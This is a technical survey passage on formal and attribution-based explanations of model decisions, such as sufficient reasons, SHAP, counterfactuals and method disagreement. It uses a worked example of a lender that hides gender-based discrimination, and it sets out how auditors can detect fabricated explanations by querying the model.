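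The theorem makes it harder for the lender to present partial lists as complete. Suppose the lender tells B that {I} is her only sufficient reason and {I, J} her only minimal change set. The minimal hitting sets of {I, J} are {I} and {J}, so the lists do not match. To repair them without mentioning gender, the lender would have to add {J} as a sufficient reason, which is false and refuted by the query (1,0,1). If B demands both complete lists, the lender therefore can't hide gender just by leaving reasons out, and has to make a false claim that can be checked.

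Long lists are hard to read, so a provider could summarise them. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) scores each feature by its formal feature attribution, the share of a decision's sufficient reasons that contain it. For A, employment and gender each score 1 and income scores 0. For B, all three features score 1/2. A feature has a positive score exactly when it is relevant, so a provider that reports these scores honestly cannot hide gender.

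### Scores for necessity and sufficiency

Real models rarely offer short reasons that guarantee a decision, so several researchers measure how close a feature comes to being necessary or sufficient. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, did this by restricting what a counterfactual search may change. They took N test cases and asked for n distinct counterfactuals for each one. Their scores for a feature are:

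necessity = (counterfactuals found by changing only this feature) / (n × N)

sufficiency = (counterfactuals found by changing any features − counterfactuals found with this feature held fixed) / (n × N)

A feature's necessity is high if changing it alone usually reverses the decision, and its sufficiency is high if the decision rarely changes while the feature keeps its value. The same formulas work for groups of features.

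The researchers scored the three features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest for 200 test cases from each of three datasets. On the German credit data, which has 20 features, none of these features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three produced almost all the counterfactuals requested. Sufficiency was close to zero on both the German data and US census income data, because the search could nearly always reverse the decision without changing the feature being scored.

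Loans from LendingClub, an online lender, were partly an exception. The company grades each loan by risk, and LIME ranked this grade first in 98% of cases. When the researchers asked for one counterfactual, changing the grade alone nearly always reversed the prediction. The grade's necessity fell quickly when they asked for more counterfactuals, and its sufficiency stayed below 20% when they used DiCE for the search.

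These figures show that the feature LIME or SHAP ranks as most important did not necessarily settle the decision, and that changing it would not necessarily have helped. This does not make the scores false, since neither method guarantees that its top feature is necessary or sufficient.

The necessity score also depends on n. Changing only a feature with two possible values, such as gender in the lender's data, can produce just one distinct counterfactual. If an auditor asks for four counterfactuals, the feature's necessity cannot exceed 25%, even if changing it reverses every decision.

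For B, gender scores 0 on both necessity and sufficiency, even though it is relevant to her rejection. Its necessity is 0 because changing only her gender leaves her rejected. Its sufficiency, with n = 1, is 0 because the search can still find a counterfactual by changing income and employment while her gender is held fixed. Mothilal and colleagues start from a broader definition of a cause, which would include gender because it allows other features to take new values first. Their necessity score uses the narrower "but-for" test, which changes only the feature being tested. An auditor also has to score pairs and larger groups of features to catch cases like B's.

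Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define the two scores as probabilities. Let c be a condition, such as short employment, and y an outcome, such as rejection:

probability of sufficiency = P(outcome is y, given that c holds)

probability of necessity = P(c holds, given that the outcome is y)

If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the probability of sufficiency is 3/4, because the model rejects three of the four kinds with short employment. The probability of necessity is 3/5, because three of the five kinds it rejects have short employment. Necessity here means the share of rejections that the condition covers, whereas Mothilal and colleagues' necessity measures whether changing a feature reverses the decision.

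Watson and colleagues connect these probabilities to SHAP. The approval rates in the earlier SHAP calculation for A are probabilities of sufficiency for approval. SHAP averages the changes in these rates, so its scores don't show which combinations of features matter. Their program, LENS, instead reports each minimal combination of features whose probability of sufficiency reaches a threshold. By contrast, *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) combines necessity and sufficiency into a single attribution score.

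On 100 German credit cases with a threshold of 0.9, LENS always found combinations of features that reached the threshold. Anchors, an earlier method that searches for one sufficient rule by sampling, fell short in 14% of cases. LENS does this by trying every combination, which soon becomes impractical because twenty features have more than a million combinations. Watson and colleagues suggest grouping raw inputs into fewer meaningful units, as they did when they reduced emails to about ten parts such as the sender and the subject line.

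### Why "almost sufficient" weakens the check

The no-query check depends on the word "every" in the definition of sufficiency. If the lender says only that short employment leads to rejection 75% of the time, that can be true even though A would have been approved as a man. The stated reason {J} and the change set {M} have no feature in common, but both statements are true because the man with high income and short employment is one of the exceptions.

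The lender can make the exceptions look negligible by choosing the population. If men with high incomes make up only 5% of applicants with short employment, the model rejects the other 95%. The lender could then accurately say that "short employment almost always leads to rejection" while still hiding the role of gender in A's case.

Watson and colleagues report an example of this in a film-review classifier, which wrongly labelled "read book forget movie" as positive. They replaced words with the neutral word "plate" in every possible combination, and found that "read", "forget" and "movie" together were sufficient for the positive label. Replacing any one of those three words reversed the label, as the theorem requires. Anchors returned a two-word rule that left out "forget", with an estimated reliability of 94%. The rule could omit "forget" only because it was an approximate sufficient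 reason rather than an exact one.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) proves a version of the check that, under extra conditions, still holds when sufficiency and necessity are only approximate. This version applies to models that output a number, such as a probability of approval. A set of features is ε-sufficient if fixing those features and averaging over the rest gives an output within ε of the original. It is ε-necessary if averaging over those features and fixing the rest gives an output within ε of the model's overall average.

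An ε-sufficient set must share a feature with every ε-necessary set if ε is less than half the distance between the original output and the overall average, and if the sufficient set stays ε-sufficient whenever we add features to it. If the two sets had no feature in common, the features outside the necessary set would include the whole sufficient set. Fixing all the features outside the necessary set would then give an output within ε of both the original and the average, which is impossible because those are more than 2ε apart. The proof also works if the necessary set, rather than the sufficient one, keeps its property when we add features.

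A set of features that is exactly sufficient for a decision always stays sufficient when more features are added, but an average output can move away from the decision as true facts are added. For example, A was rejected, and her chance of rejection is 5/8 when nothing is known about her but only 1/4 once we know that her income is high. An auditor who receives an approximate reason should therefore ask for its exceptions, or for a guarantee that it holds when more of the applicant's data is known.

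### Counterfactuals that hold over a region

An ordinary counterfactual describes one changed input and doesn't show what the model would do with similar inputs. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who tries to reach the income and account balance in her counterfactual. She assumes that the counterfactual will still apply when she is two years older, or if she exceeds the targets, but either assumption can be wrong if the model is complicated.

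*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) proposes conjunctive counterfactuals, which guarantee the new decision for every input in a region. Each one specifies the features to change, a changed input that supplies their new values, and a set of features that must keep their old values, called the support. All other features may vary freely.

The program builds the explanation in three steps. It first finds a minimal change set and an input that reverses the decision by changing only those features. It then finds a sufficient reason for the new decision that includes all the changed features, which the researchers prove always exists. Finally, it takes the other features in that reason as the support. For A, the program might start with employment. The model approves the changed input, (1,1,0), and the sufficient reason for that approval is {I, J},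 income and employment. The support is therefore income, and the lender can tell A, "With long employment, and your income still high, you would be approved whatever your gender."

This guarantee is stronger than the plain counterfactual and easier to test, because any rejected applicant with a high income and long employment would disprove it. But it could also mislead A badly. Gender would not matter if she had long employment, and she may well take this to mean that it did not matter to her rejection. The guarantee also does not limit which change the lender picks, since the researchers prove that conjunctive counterfactuals and minimal change sets allow exactly the same smallest sets of changed features.

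A more demanding type of counterfactual, following the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, would have revealed gender here. It covers all the closest inputs that receive a different decision, meaning those with the fewest changed features. For A, the result is "long employment or being a man". For B, it is "a high income, together with either long employment or being a man". Even this version can omit a relevant feature if reversing the decision through that feature requires changing more features than the minimum.

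It also takes a lot of computation. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva compared the methods on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, using boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The search for all the closest inputs reached its five-minute limit in 428 cases. When it finished, it found a median of 19 closest inputs and a maximum of 17,697. The program for conjunctive counterfactuals finished every time on a laptop, for the boosted trees and for small neural networks trained on the same datasets.

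| Conjunctive counterfactuals | Boosted trees | Small neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Time, mean (median) | 2.10 s (0.50 s) | 0.31 s (0.08 s) |
| Features changed, mean (median) | 1.97 (1) | 2.06 (1) |
| Features in the support, mean (median) | 8.24 (7) | 20.58 (17) |
| Share of features free to vary | 58.3% | 17.4% |
| Guarantee covers only one input | 0.2% | 21.8% |

The guarantees were much more useful for the trees than for the neural networks, where more than a fifth of them covered only a single input and so added nothing to an ordinary counterfactual. Choosing a changed input that the network classified more confidently reduced that share to 11.8%.

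Despite the guarantee, conjunctive counterfactuals changed no more features than DiCE's in 87% of cases for the boosted trees and 80% for the networks. They also changed far fewer features than Wachter and colleagues' method, which changed about 20 on average, but that method is designed to limit the total size of the changes rather than their number.

### Which models allow exact answers

A program can find a sufficient reason by starting with all the applicant's features and trying to drop them one at a time. It drops a feature only if every input that matches the applicant on the remaining features would receive the same decision. For A, the program can drop income, since short employment and being a woman still guarantee rejection, but it must keep the other two.

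B's explanation depends on the order in which the program tries to drop features. If it tries income first, it ends with {J, M} and reveals gender. If it tries gender first, it can also drop employment and ends with {I}. A lender could therefore keep gender out of B's explanation by choosing the order, even with an entirely correct program.

The difficult part is asking about every possible input at once. Programs do this by translating the model into logical or mathematical constraints and passing them to a solver, so they need the model's internals. How well this works depends on the kind of model. Marques-Silva described the state of the field in 2022:

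- For decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotonic models, efficient algorithms can find a sufficient reason. A monotonic model never responds to an improvement in a feature with a worse decision. To check that some features guarantee rejection, a program only needs to give all the others their most favourable values.
- For decision lists, random forests and boosted trees, the problem is hard in the worst case, but solvers usually handle it quickly.
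- For neural networks and Bayesian network classifiers, the problem is hard, and the algorithms of the time did not cope with large models.

The neural networks in the 2026 experiments had between 273 and 1,121 adjustable parameters, so their fast results do not extend to networks of the size used for images or language.

Even a readable decision tree needs this analysis. Marques-Silva gives a tree for tic-tac-toe positions in which one path tests five features, although two of them are enough to guarantee the result. A provider who quotes the whole path gives a true reason that includes unnecessary features, and these can make an overlap with a counterfactual look more meaningful than it is.

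Complete lists take longer to compute than single reasons but are feasible for some models in commercial use. Ignatiev and colleagues listed every sufficient reason and every minimal change set for boosted trees on six datasets. Census income cases averaged 1.4 seconds, with about 9 sufficient reasons and 12 minimal change sets. German credit cases averaged 16.9 seconds, with 59 sufficient reasons and 67 minimal change sets, and the slowest took 193 seconds. A lender using such a model could not plausibly refuse to give a regulator the full lists on the grounds that they require too much computing.

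For some models, it is easiest to compute the change sets first. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes cases in which a program can find all of them in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. The program can then derive the sufficient reasons as the minimal hitting sets of the change sets. This second step can still be slow, because a modest number of change sets may have very many minimal hitting sets.

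An auditor with only query access cannot use these solvers. One query can confirm a counterfactual or refute a claimed sufficient reason, but confirming a sufficient reason may require a query for every combination of the remaining features' values. When the reason is one of three yes-or-no features, as with B's low income, this takes at most four queries, but with thirty such features it could take more than 500 million.

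## When honest explanations disagree

Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals are exact claims that a single exception refutes, but feature attributions are a different kind of claim. Suppose the lender, now honest, sends applicant A her SHAP scores and her counterfactuals. The scores give her high income a sizeable role, but neither counterfactual changes income and no sufficient reason for her rejection contains it. Everything she received is correct, but A might conclude that the lender made some of it up.

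### What a SHAP score measures

SHAP uses Shapley's formula. Let n be the number of features, and let φ(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the rest vary. The score of feature i is

score(i) = sum, over every set S that leaves out i, of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [φ(S with i added) − φ(S)]

Here |S| is the number of features in S. Each bracket is the change in the average output when feature i becomes known, and the factor before it is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, this share is 1/3 when no other feature is known, 1/6 for each case where one other is known, and 1/3 when both others are known.

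If all eight kinds of applicant are equally likely, the averages for A are:

| Known about A | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| nothing | 3/8 |
| income | 3/4 |
| employment | 1/4 |
| gender | 1/4 |
| income and employment | 1/2 |
| income and gender | 1/2 |
| employment and gender | 0 |
| everything | 0 |

Her scores follow directly:

income = 1/3 × (3/4 − 3/8) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 1/4) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 1/4) + 1/3 × (0 − 0) = +0.208

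employment = 1/3 × (1/4 − 3/8) + 1/6 × (1/2 − 3/4) + 1/6 × (0 − 1/4) + 1/3 × (0 − 1/2) = −0.292

Gender plays the same role in the model as employment, so it also scores −0.292. The three scores add up to −0.375, which is A's output of 0 minus the average of 3/8.

Only the last term for income holds both A's employment and her gender fixed, and it is zero. The rest of the score comes from applicants with longer employment, a different gender or both, for whom a high income helps.

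### Scores and relevance

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, computed exact Shapley scores for all 65,536 possible models with four yes-or-no features, treating all inputs as equally likely. In 99.67% of the models, an irrelevant feature had a non-zero score for at least one input. In 61.72%, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input, ignoring signs, though this happened in only about 10% of the million or so combinations of model and input. For models built from six small public datasets, it happened for 3% to 59% of inputs.

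Larger models have the same problem. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that for any number of features from four upwards, there is a model for which an irrelevant feature gets the largest Shapley value. In the paper's example, the model outputs 1 when the fourth feature is 1 and exactly one of the first three is 0. When all four features are 1, it outputs 0. Changing any one of the first three then changes the output to 1, while changing the fourth never helps to do so. Yet the fourth feature has a Shapley value of 0.17, and the others have −0.12 each.

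They also proved that, for any odd number of features of at least three, a relevant feature can score exactly zero. To adapt their smallest example to lending, suppose a lender judges men only by income and women only by length of employment, and it rejects a woman with a low income and short employment. Gender is relevant because being a woman and having short employment together guarantee the rejection. But learning her gender raises the expected approval rate in some orderings and lowers it by the same amount in others, so her gender score is 0. Even if the score is computed honestly, an auditor cannot conclude from it that gender played no part.

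Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, argue from such cases that Shapley values can mislead people about which features matter. The natural reply is that Shapley values serve a different purpose, which is to divide the gap between this output and an average one among the features, and a high income does raise A's chances above the average. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue more generally that every attribution method rests on assumptions, so deciding which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually means deciding which assumptions one prefers.

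Huang and Marques-Silva answer this defense by quoting earlier advocates of Shapley values, who wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction receives a contribution of 0. This is true of a feature that the model never uses, but an applicant will take "the prediction" to mean the one about her. The defense therefore applies to the mathematics, but not to the common practice of presenting the scores as a ranking of the reasons for one decision.

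Some alternative scores are consistent with relevance. Huang and Marques-Silva propose listing all the sufficient reasons and scoring each feature by how often it appears in them, with more weight for smaller reasons. Income would then score 0 for A and rank first for B, because B's low income is a sufficient reason by itself. Formal feature attribution, described earlier, is the unweighted version.

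The drawback is computation time. For one class of logical circuits, programs can calculate exact Shapley values quickly, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast solutions to many other hard problems. A score that is zero for all irrelevant features and no others would identify the relevant features, so it cannot be computed as quickly as Shapley values unless such a method exists.

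Mothilal and colleagues instead score each feature by the share of generated counterfactuals that change it. With A's two single-feature counterfactuals, employment and gender would each score 1/2 and income would score 0. These scores can't conflict with the counterfactuals used to compute them, but they depend on which counterfactuals the search finds.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

An auditor might still hope to infer from an attribution how the model would respond to a change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for many models this inference has no guarantee better than guessing. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

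- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline, which is the case or set of cases used for comparison.
- Linearity: if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP has both. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the input.

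The theorem also assumes that the features vary continuously, though the researchers say it extends to features with more than a few distinct values. The baseline must include cases outside the neighbourhood the auditor is asking about. The family of possible models must be flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way further off, as moderately sized neural networks are. The theorem does not cover our lender's model, because its three features are all yes-or-no.

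Suppose an auditor wants to choose between two hypotheses about an applicant, for example that her output rises with income or that it falls. The auditor can use any rule that looks only at the attribution. The rule's specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, that it accepts that hypothesis. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second, that it rejects the first. The theorem states that

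specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for both, which already reaches this limit.

For example, suppose a model uses only income and gives an applicant on £30,000 a 40% chance of approval, which is also its average over the baseline. Completeness then requires her income score to be 0. But the chance of approval could be rising, falling or flat around £30,000, because the model's behaviour at other incomes can always bring the average back to 40%. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model exists for any combination of local behaviour and score.

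So a positive score for income does not imply that more income would help, and a score of zero does not imply that income made no difference. The paper cites a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival outcome. The theorem does not show that this conclusion was wrong, only that the scores could not support it.

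Because the theorem concerns the worst case, real models might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution indicated both which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients, which use only the model's behaviour near the input, did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method beat guessing on the images.

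Some inferences remain possible. All the common methods work for linear models, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Querying the model directly also works if there is a limit on how fast its output can change. In one example with ten features, the researchers estimate that about 20,000 queries would detect a meaningful response to a 5% change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, that a single group of correlated features is enough to make individual scores fail even for very simple functions, and recommends scoring groups of features instead.

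### Different comparisons give different answers

Two honest providers can also use the same formula with different baselines. Here are A's Shapley scores when the unknown features take their values from four different baselines:

| Baseline | Income | Employment | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight kinds of applicant | +0.208 | −0.292 | −0.292 |
| A man with high income and long employment | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
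| A woman with high income and long employment | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Applicant B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is correct. The third explains why the model rejected A but approved another woman, and gender can't account for that difference. A lender might choose this baseline to hide the role of gender, or simply because it seems natural to compare A with a similar applicant who succeeded. Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the baseline a fault only if the provider does not state which baseline it used, or presents the result as the only possible answer.

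Correlated features also create a choice about how SHAP fills in an unknown feature. It can draw the value independently of the known features, or from people who share the known values. The two versions agree only when the features are independent.

The second lender ignores gender and approves anyone with a high income and long employment. Suppose half of the applicants are men, half of each sex have high incomes, and 75% of men but only 25% of women have long employment. For a woman with a high income and short employment, the independent version gives gender a score of 0. The version that uses correlations gives it −0.083, because women are less likely to have long employment. Changing her recorded gender would not change the decision, so a counterfactual test would show that the lender did not use it, even though this attribution seems to suggest that it did.

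Changing an input is also different from changing a person's life. If this woman had been a man, she might well have held her job for longer, and the lender would then have approved her. A test that changes only the gender entry is the right one for deciding whether the model uses gender, but it leaves out this effect and any other disadvantage she has faced as a woman.

The gap between features and real actions also affects advice. An applicant told to raise her income may do so by changing jobs, lose her long employment, and be rejected again. The second rejection looks like evidence that the first explanation was false, so an auditor would have to check whether her other recorded features had stayed the same. Barocas and colleagues, who raised this problem, conclude that whoever designs the explanation must make subjective choices to close the gap.

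Counterfactuals can also differ from one another, as A's two do, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either. Wachter and colleagues suggested that giving people several diverse counterfactuals may be more helpful than giving them only the closest one. Hinns and colleagues note that methods differ most when they aim for different qualities, such as a small total change, few changed features or a realistic result. Even a single method can give different answers from different random starting points.

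Approximation adds further noise to attributions. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the standard SHAP software with exact Shapley values on 3,200 inputs, using the same assumptions for both about how common each input was. The software's ranking of features matched the exact ranking for only 3.53% of the inputs. For more than 70%, it ordered over four pairs of features incorrectly.

The model may also have changed between two explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different types of model that made the same predictions and found that their attributions differed. A provider that replaces its model could therefore give two identical applicants the same decision but different attributions.

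### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Of these, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable.

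The researchers then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on their seven-feature version of COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, which has more features. On news articles, they compared each method's 11 highest-scoring words, and most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of these words the same rank.

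How well the methods agreed on images depended on what counted as a feature. When LIME and SHAP both scored whole regions of an image, their rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

Mothilal and colleagues compared attributions with counterfactuals. On the German credit data, the scores they built from DiCE's counterfactuals had a correlation below 0.25, and sometimes a negative one, with the scores from LIME and SHAP. The two features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average were DiCE's top two in 98% of cases. They also studied a model that uses more than 200 features to predict whether a hospital will admit a patient. DiCE ranked the triage information first, LIME the patient's main complaint,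 and SHAP the demographic features.

Counterfactual methods also disagree with one another. Goethals and colleagues list the widely varying explanations that ten algorithms returned for one applicant in an Australian credit dataset, and cite work by Brughmans and colleagues on the problem. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines models that detect floods in radar images and attributes some of the disagreement to settings within a single method.

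None of these researchers was trying to deceive anyone. If honest methods conflict this often, a conflict between two of them is weak evidence of fabrication. It is still a good reason to look further, and the flood study warns against relying on one explanation without additional checks when explanations disagree strongly.

Several methods can be wrong together, so agreement between them is not strong evidence of honesty either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) even makes agreement between explanation methods a training objective, so that a developer can control how much they differ. In 86% of responses in a second study by Krishna and colleagues, practitioners either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

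### How to read a conflict

An auditor faced with two conflicting explanations should first work out what kind of claim each one makes.

| Statement to applicant A | Kind of claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "You would have been approved with long employment." | Exact, about one changed input | The model rejects that input |
| "Short employment and being a woman guarantee rejection." | Exact, about every such applicant | One approval |
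| "Your gender scored −0.292." | Average against a baseline | A recalculation with the same baseline and method |
| "Staying in your job will get you the loan." | Prediction about her life | Only what happens later |

If two exact claims about the same version of the model and the same range of inputs conflict, at least one is false.

If one of the claims is an average, the auditor should ask the provider for

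1. the baseline, and whether it is the same for every applicant
2. how the method fills in unknown features, in particular whether it uses correlations
3. the software, its settings, the number of samples and the random seed
4. the version of the model.

With this information, the auditor can check the arithmetic. Suppose the lender says its baseline is all eight kinds of applicant, and reports +0.208 for income, −0.292 for employment and 0 for gender. These add up to about −0.08 instead of −0.375, so the lender has made a mistake or removed a score. A more careful lender could keep the total correct by adding gender's share to employment's, and only a full recalculation would reveal the change.

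Even a correct score doesn't settle whether gender mattered to A's rejection. The auditor should also ask the lender for an exact claim about whether gender belongs to any minimal change set for this decision. If the lender says it doesn't, a single query with A's gender changed proves the claim wrong.

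## Testing an explanation by querying the model

Changing A's gender exposes the lender with a single query, but changing B's does not. Le Merrer and Trédan studied how hard it is to find a revealing case when the provider wants to hide it, which they call the bouncer problem. A bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour gives each a more acceptable reason, such as their white shoes. The person turned away can't tell that this is a lie, but anyone who sees the bouncer admit another guest in white shoes knows that the shoes were not the reason.

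### An innocent model for every applicant

A provider can fabricate an explanation using what Le Merrer and Trédan call the public relations attack. It makes the decision with its real model, then invents a second model that ignores the features it wants to hide but gives the applicant the same decision. It sends the applicant the real decision with an explanation of the second model. It can invent a different model for the next applicant.

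For applicant A, the lender can invent the rule "I and J", which approves people with a high income and long employment. This rule rejects A because her employment is short, so the lender can give her short employment as the reason. The real model approves a man with the same income and employment, so the lender needs a different rule for him. The rule "I" approves anyone with a high income, so the lender can tell him that his high income got him the loan.

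These rules are easy to invent. If the real model is a decision tree, the provider can remove every test of a hidden feature and keep the branch that matches the applicant's value. Our lender can likewise replace M in its formula with the applicant's actual gender, which leaves "I and J" for every woman and "I" for every man.

A single explanation can never expose the attack. A can check that the reason fits her data and agrees with her rejection, but a fabricated reason passes both checks. For any decision, an innocent model exists that would produce it. The simplest one rejects A's exact combination of income and employment and approves everyone else. An honest provider using that model would send A the same decision and explanation, so she cannot tell the two providers apart.

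The provider also has many innocent models to choose from. We can pair each one with the model that reverses all its decisions. Exactly one model in each pair matches the decision the applicant received, so half of all innocent models match it. For example, there are 16 possible rules based on income and employment alone, and eight of them reject A. Some of the eight are absurd, such as approving only people with low incomes, but the lender needs just one that sounds reasonable.

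### Incoherent pairs

A weakness of the attack is that the explanations invented for different applicants may contradict each other. An incoherent pair is two inputs that match on every feature the provider admits to using but receive different decisions. A and the man with her income and employment form such a pair if the lender admits to using only those two features.

Le Merrer and Trédan proved that an incoherent pair exists exactly when the model uses a hidden feature:

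1. If the model ignores the hidden features, two people with the same admitted features always get the same decision, so there is no incoherent pair.
2. Now suppose there is no incoherent pair. Record everyone as having the same hidden features, for example by entering every applicant as a woman. Each altered record agrees with the original on all the admitted features, so no decision changes. The admitted features alone therefore determine every decision.

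An auditor who tried every possible input would certainly find a pair if the model used a hidden feature. With three yes-or-no features this takes eight queries, but with thirty it takes more than a billion. The auditor also needs the provider to commit to a list of admitted features. Otherwise, the lender could attribute the difference between A and the man to something else in their records, such as postcodes.

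### How many trials an auditor needs

Le Merrer and Trédan measured how often an auditor would find a pair by chance. They trained 30 small neural networks to predict credit risk from a 24-feature version of the German credit data and treated four features as hidden: employment, sex and status (a single feature), age, and being a foreigner. For each network, they took 50 customers and gave each one the hidden features of the other 49 in turn. Swapping all four features together changed the decision in 4.25% of trials on average.

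They found more pairs (8.09%) when they set one randomly chosen hidden feature to a random value. But this can produce odd customers, whom a provider might recognise as tests.

We can calculate how many trials an auditor needs from the rate p at which a trial finds a pair. If the trials are independent, the probability that n of them all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 99% chance of finding at least one pair, the auditor needs this probability to be 0.01, which gives

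n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.0425, the result is 106.04 trials. Le Merrer and Trédan report 160, which is the number for 99.9% confidence rather than the 99% they state. Their figures for the single features also match 99.9%, but those for employment and age are swapped. The table gives the corrected numbers, rounded up.

| Hidden features swapped | Decisions changed | Trials for 99% | Trials for 99.9% |
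|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Foreigner | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

A real auditor doesn't know p in advance, and p varied between networks. The rate for all four features had a standard deviation of 3.13 percentage points. A network one standard deviation below the average would have a rate of 1.12%, and the auditor would need 409 trials. An auditor who runs 107 trials and finds nothing can conclude that the rate is probably below 4.25%, but not that the model ignores the hidden features.

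The rate depends on how strongly the model discriminates. If being recorded as a man never counts against anyone, Le Merrer and Trédan's analysis implies that the chance of finding a pair by changing a random applicant's gender is the approval rate with everyone recorded as a man minus the approval rate with everyone recorded as a woman. For our lender, this is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, so 17 trials are enough.

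As a rule of thumb, US employment regulators treat it as a sign of discrimination when one group's success rate is below 80% of another's. A lender exactly at that threshold might approve 50% of men and 40% of otherwise identical women, and an auditor would then need 44 trials. If the lender approved 5% and 4%, the ratio would be the same, but the auditor would need 459 trials because the lender would reject both applicants in most of them.

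### Testing one claim at a time

An auditor can test the provider's list of admitted features by looking for incoherent pairs. The auditor can test other claims more directly, and the number of queries needed depends on how many inputs the claim covers.

An auditor can use one query to check whether a counterfactual is true. But a provider that calls a counterfactual the closest one also claims that no smaller change would have reversed the decision. Dasgupta and colleagues treat this as a claim that every input nearer to the applicant than the counterfactual receives the original decision. The auditor can sample these inputs, and a single reversal refutes the claim.

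In principle, this would catch the networks that Slack and colleagues trained to make counterfactuals look fair, because members of the favoured group can get a better decision with a much smaller change than the counterfactuals show. But an auditor who sampled at random would have to find that change by chance among 99 features.

A claimed sufficient reason usually covers too many inputs to try them all, so the auditor has to sample, holding the features in the reason fixed and varying the rest. The formula for n applies again. If 1% of the inputs are exceptions, 459 random samples have a 99% chance of including at least one. If the auditor finds none, exceptions probably make up less than 1% of the kind of people sampled, but the reason could still be false.

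### Scoring many explanations at once

A regulator may want to know how reliable a provider's explanations are overall. Dasgupta and colleagues propose two measures for this:

- Consistency is the probability that someone who receives the same explanation as you also receives the same decision.
- Sufficiency is the probability that someone to whom your explanation applies receives the same decision as you, even if the provider gave that person a different explanation.

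Each measure has a value for every person, and the average of these values describes the whole system.

Sufficiency is harder for a dishonest provider to fake than consistency. Suppose the lender gives short employment as the reason to A and B, and to nobody else. Both were rejected, so this explanation has perfect consistency. But its sufficiency is only 3/4 if all kinds of applicant are equally common, because it also applies to the men the model approves despite their short employment. A provider can always achieve perfect consistency by never giving the same reason for an approval and a rejection. SHAP always has perfect consistency because its scores add up to the model's output minus a constant.

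To estimate sufficiency, an auditor collects the decisions and explanations of n people. For each person, let b be the number of people in the sample to whom that person's explanation applies, and let a be the number of those who received the same decision. Both counts include the person. The person's score is

(a − 1) / (b − 1)

or 0 if the explanation applies to nobody else. The estimate is the average score. For example, if 41 people in the sample have short employment and the model rejected 31 of them, including A, then A scores 30/40 = 0.75. The estimator for consistency is the same, except that b counts the people who received the same explanation.

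Dasgupta and colleagues proved that the mean squared error of the estimate is at most

4/n + (sum over all explanations of p × e^(−(n − 1)q))²

where p is the share of people who receive an explanation and q is the share to whom it applies, or who receive it when the auditor is estimating consistency. The first term is random noise. The second reflects explanations that occur only once in the sample, which score 0 however good they are. If the provider has K possible explanations, an auditor can keep the mean squared error below ε with a sample of

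n ≥ K × (12/ε) × ln(3/ε)

For a typical error of 0.1, ε is 0.01 and the auditor needs about 6,800 people per possible explanation. This is a worst-case guarantee, and real tests can need far fewer. One experiment used decision trees that explained their own decisions, so the true scores were 1. The largest tree had 2,048 possible explanations, which would require about 14 million people under the formula, but the estimate reached 0.9 with 4,300.

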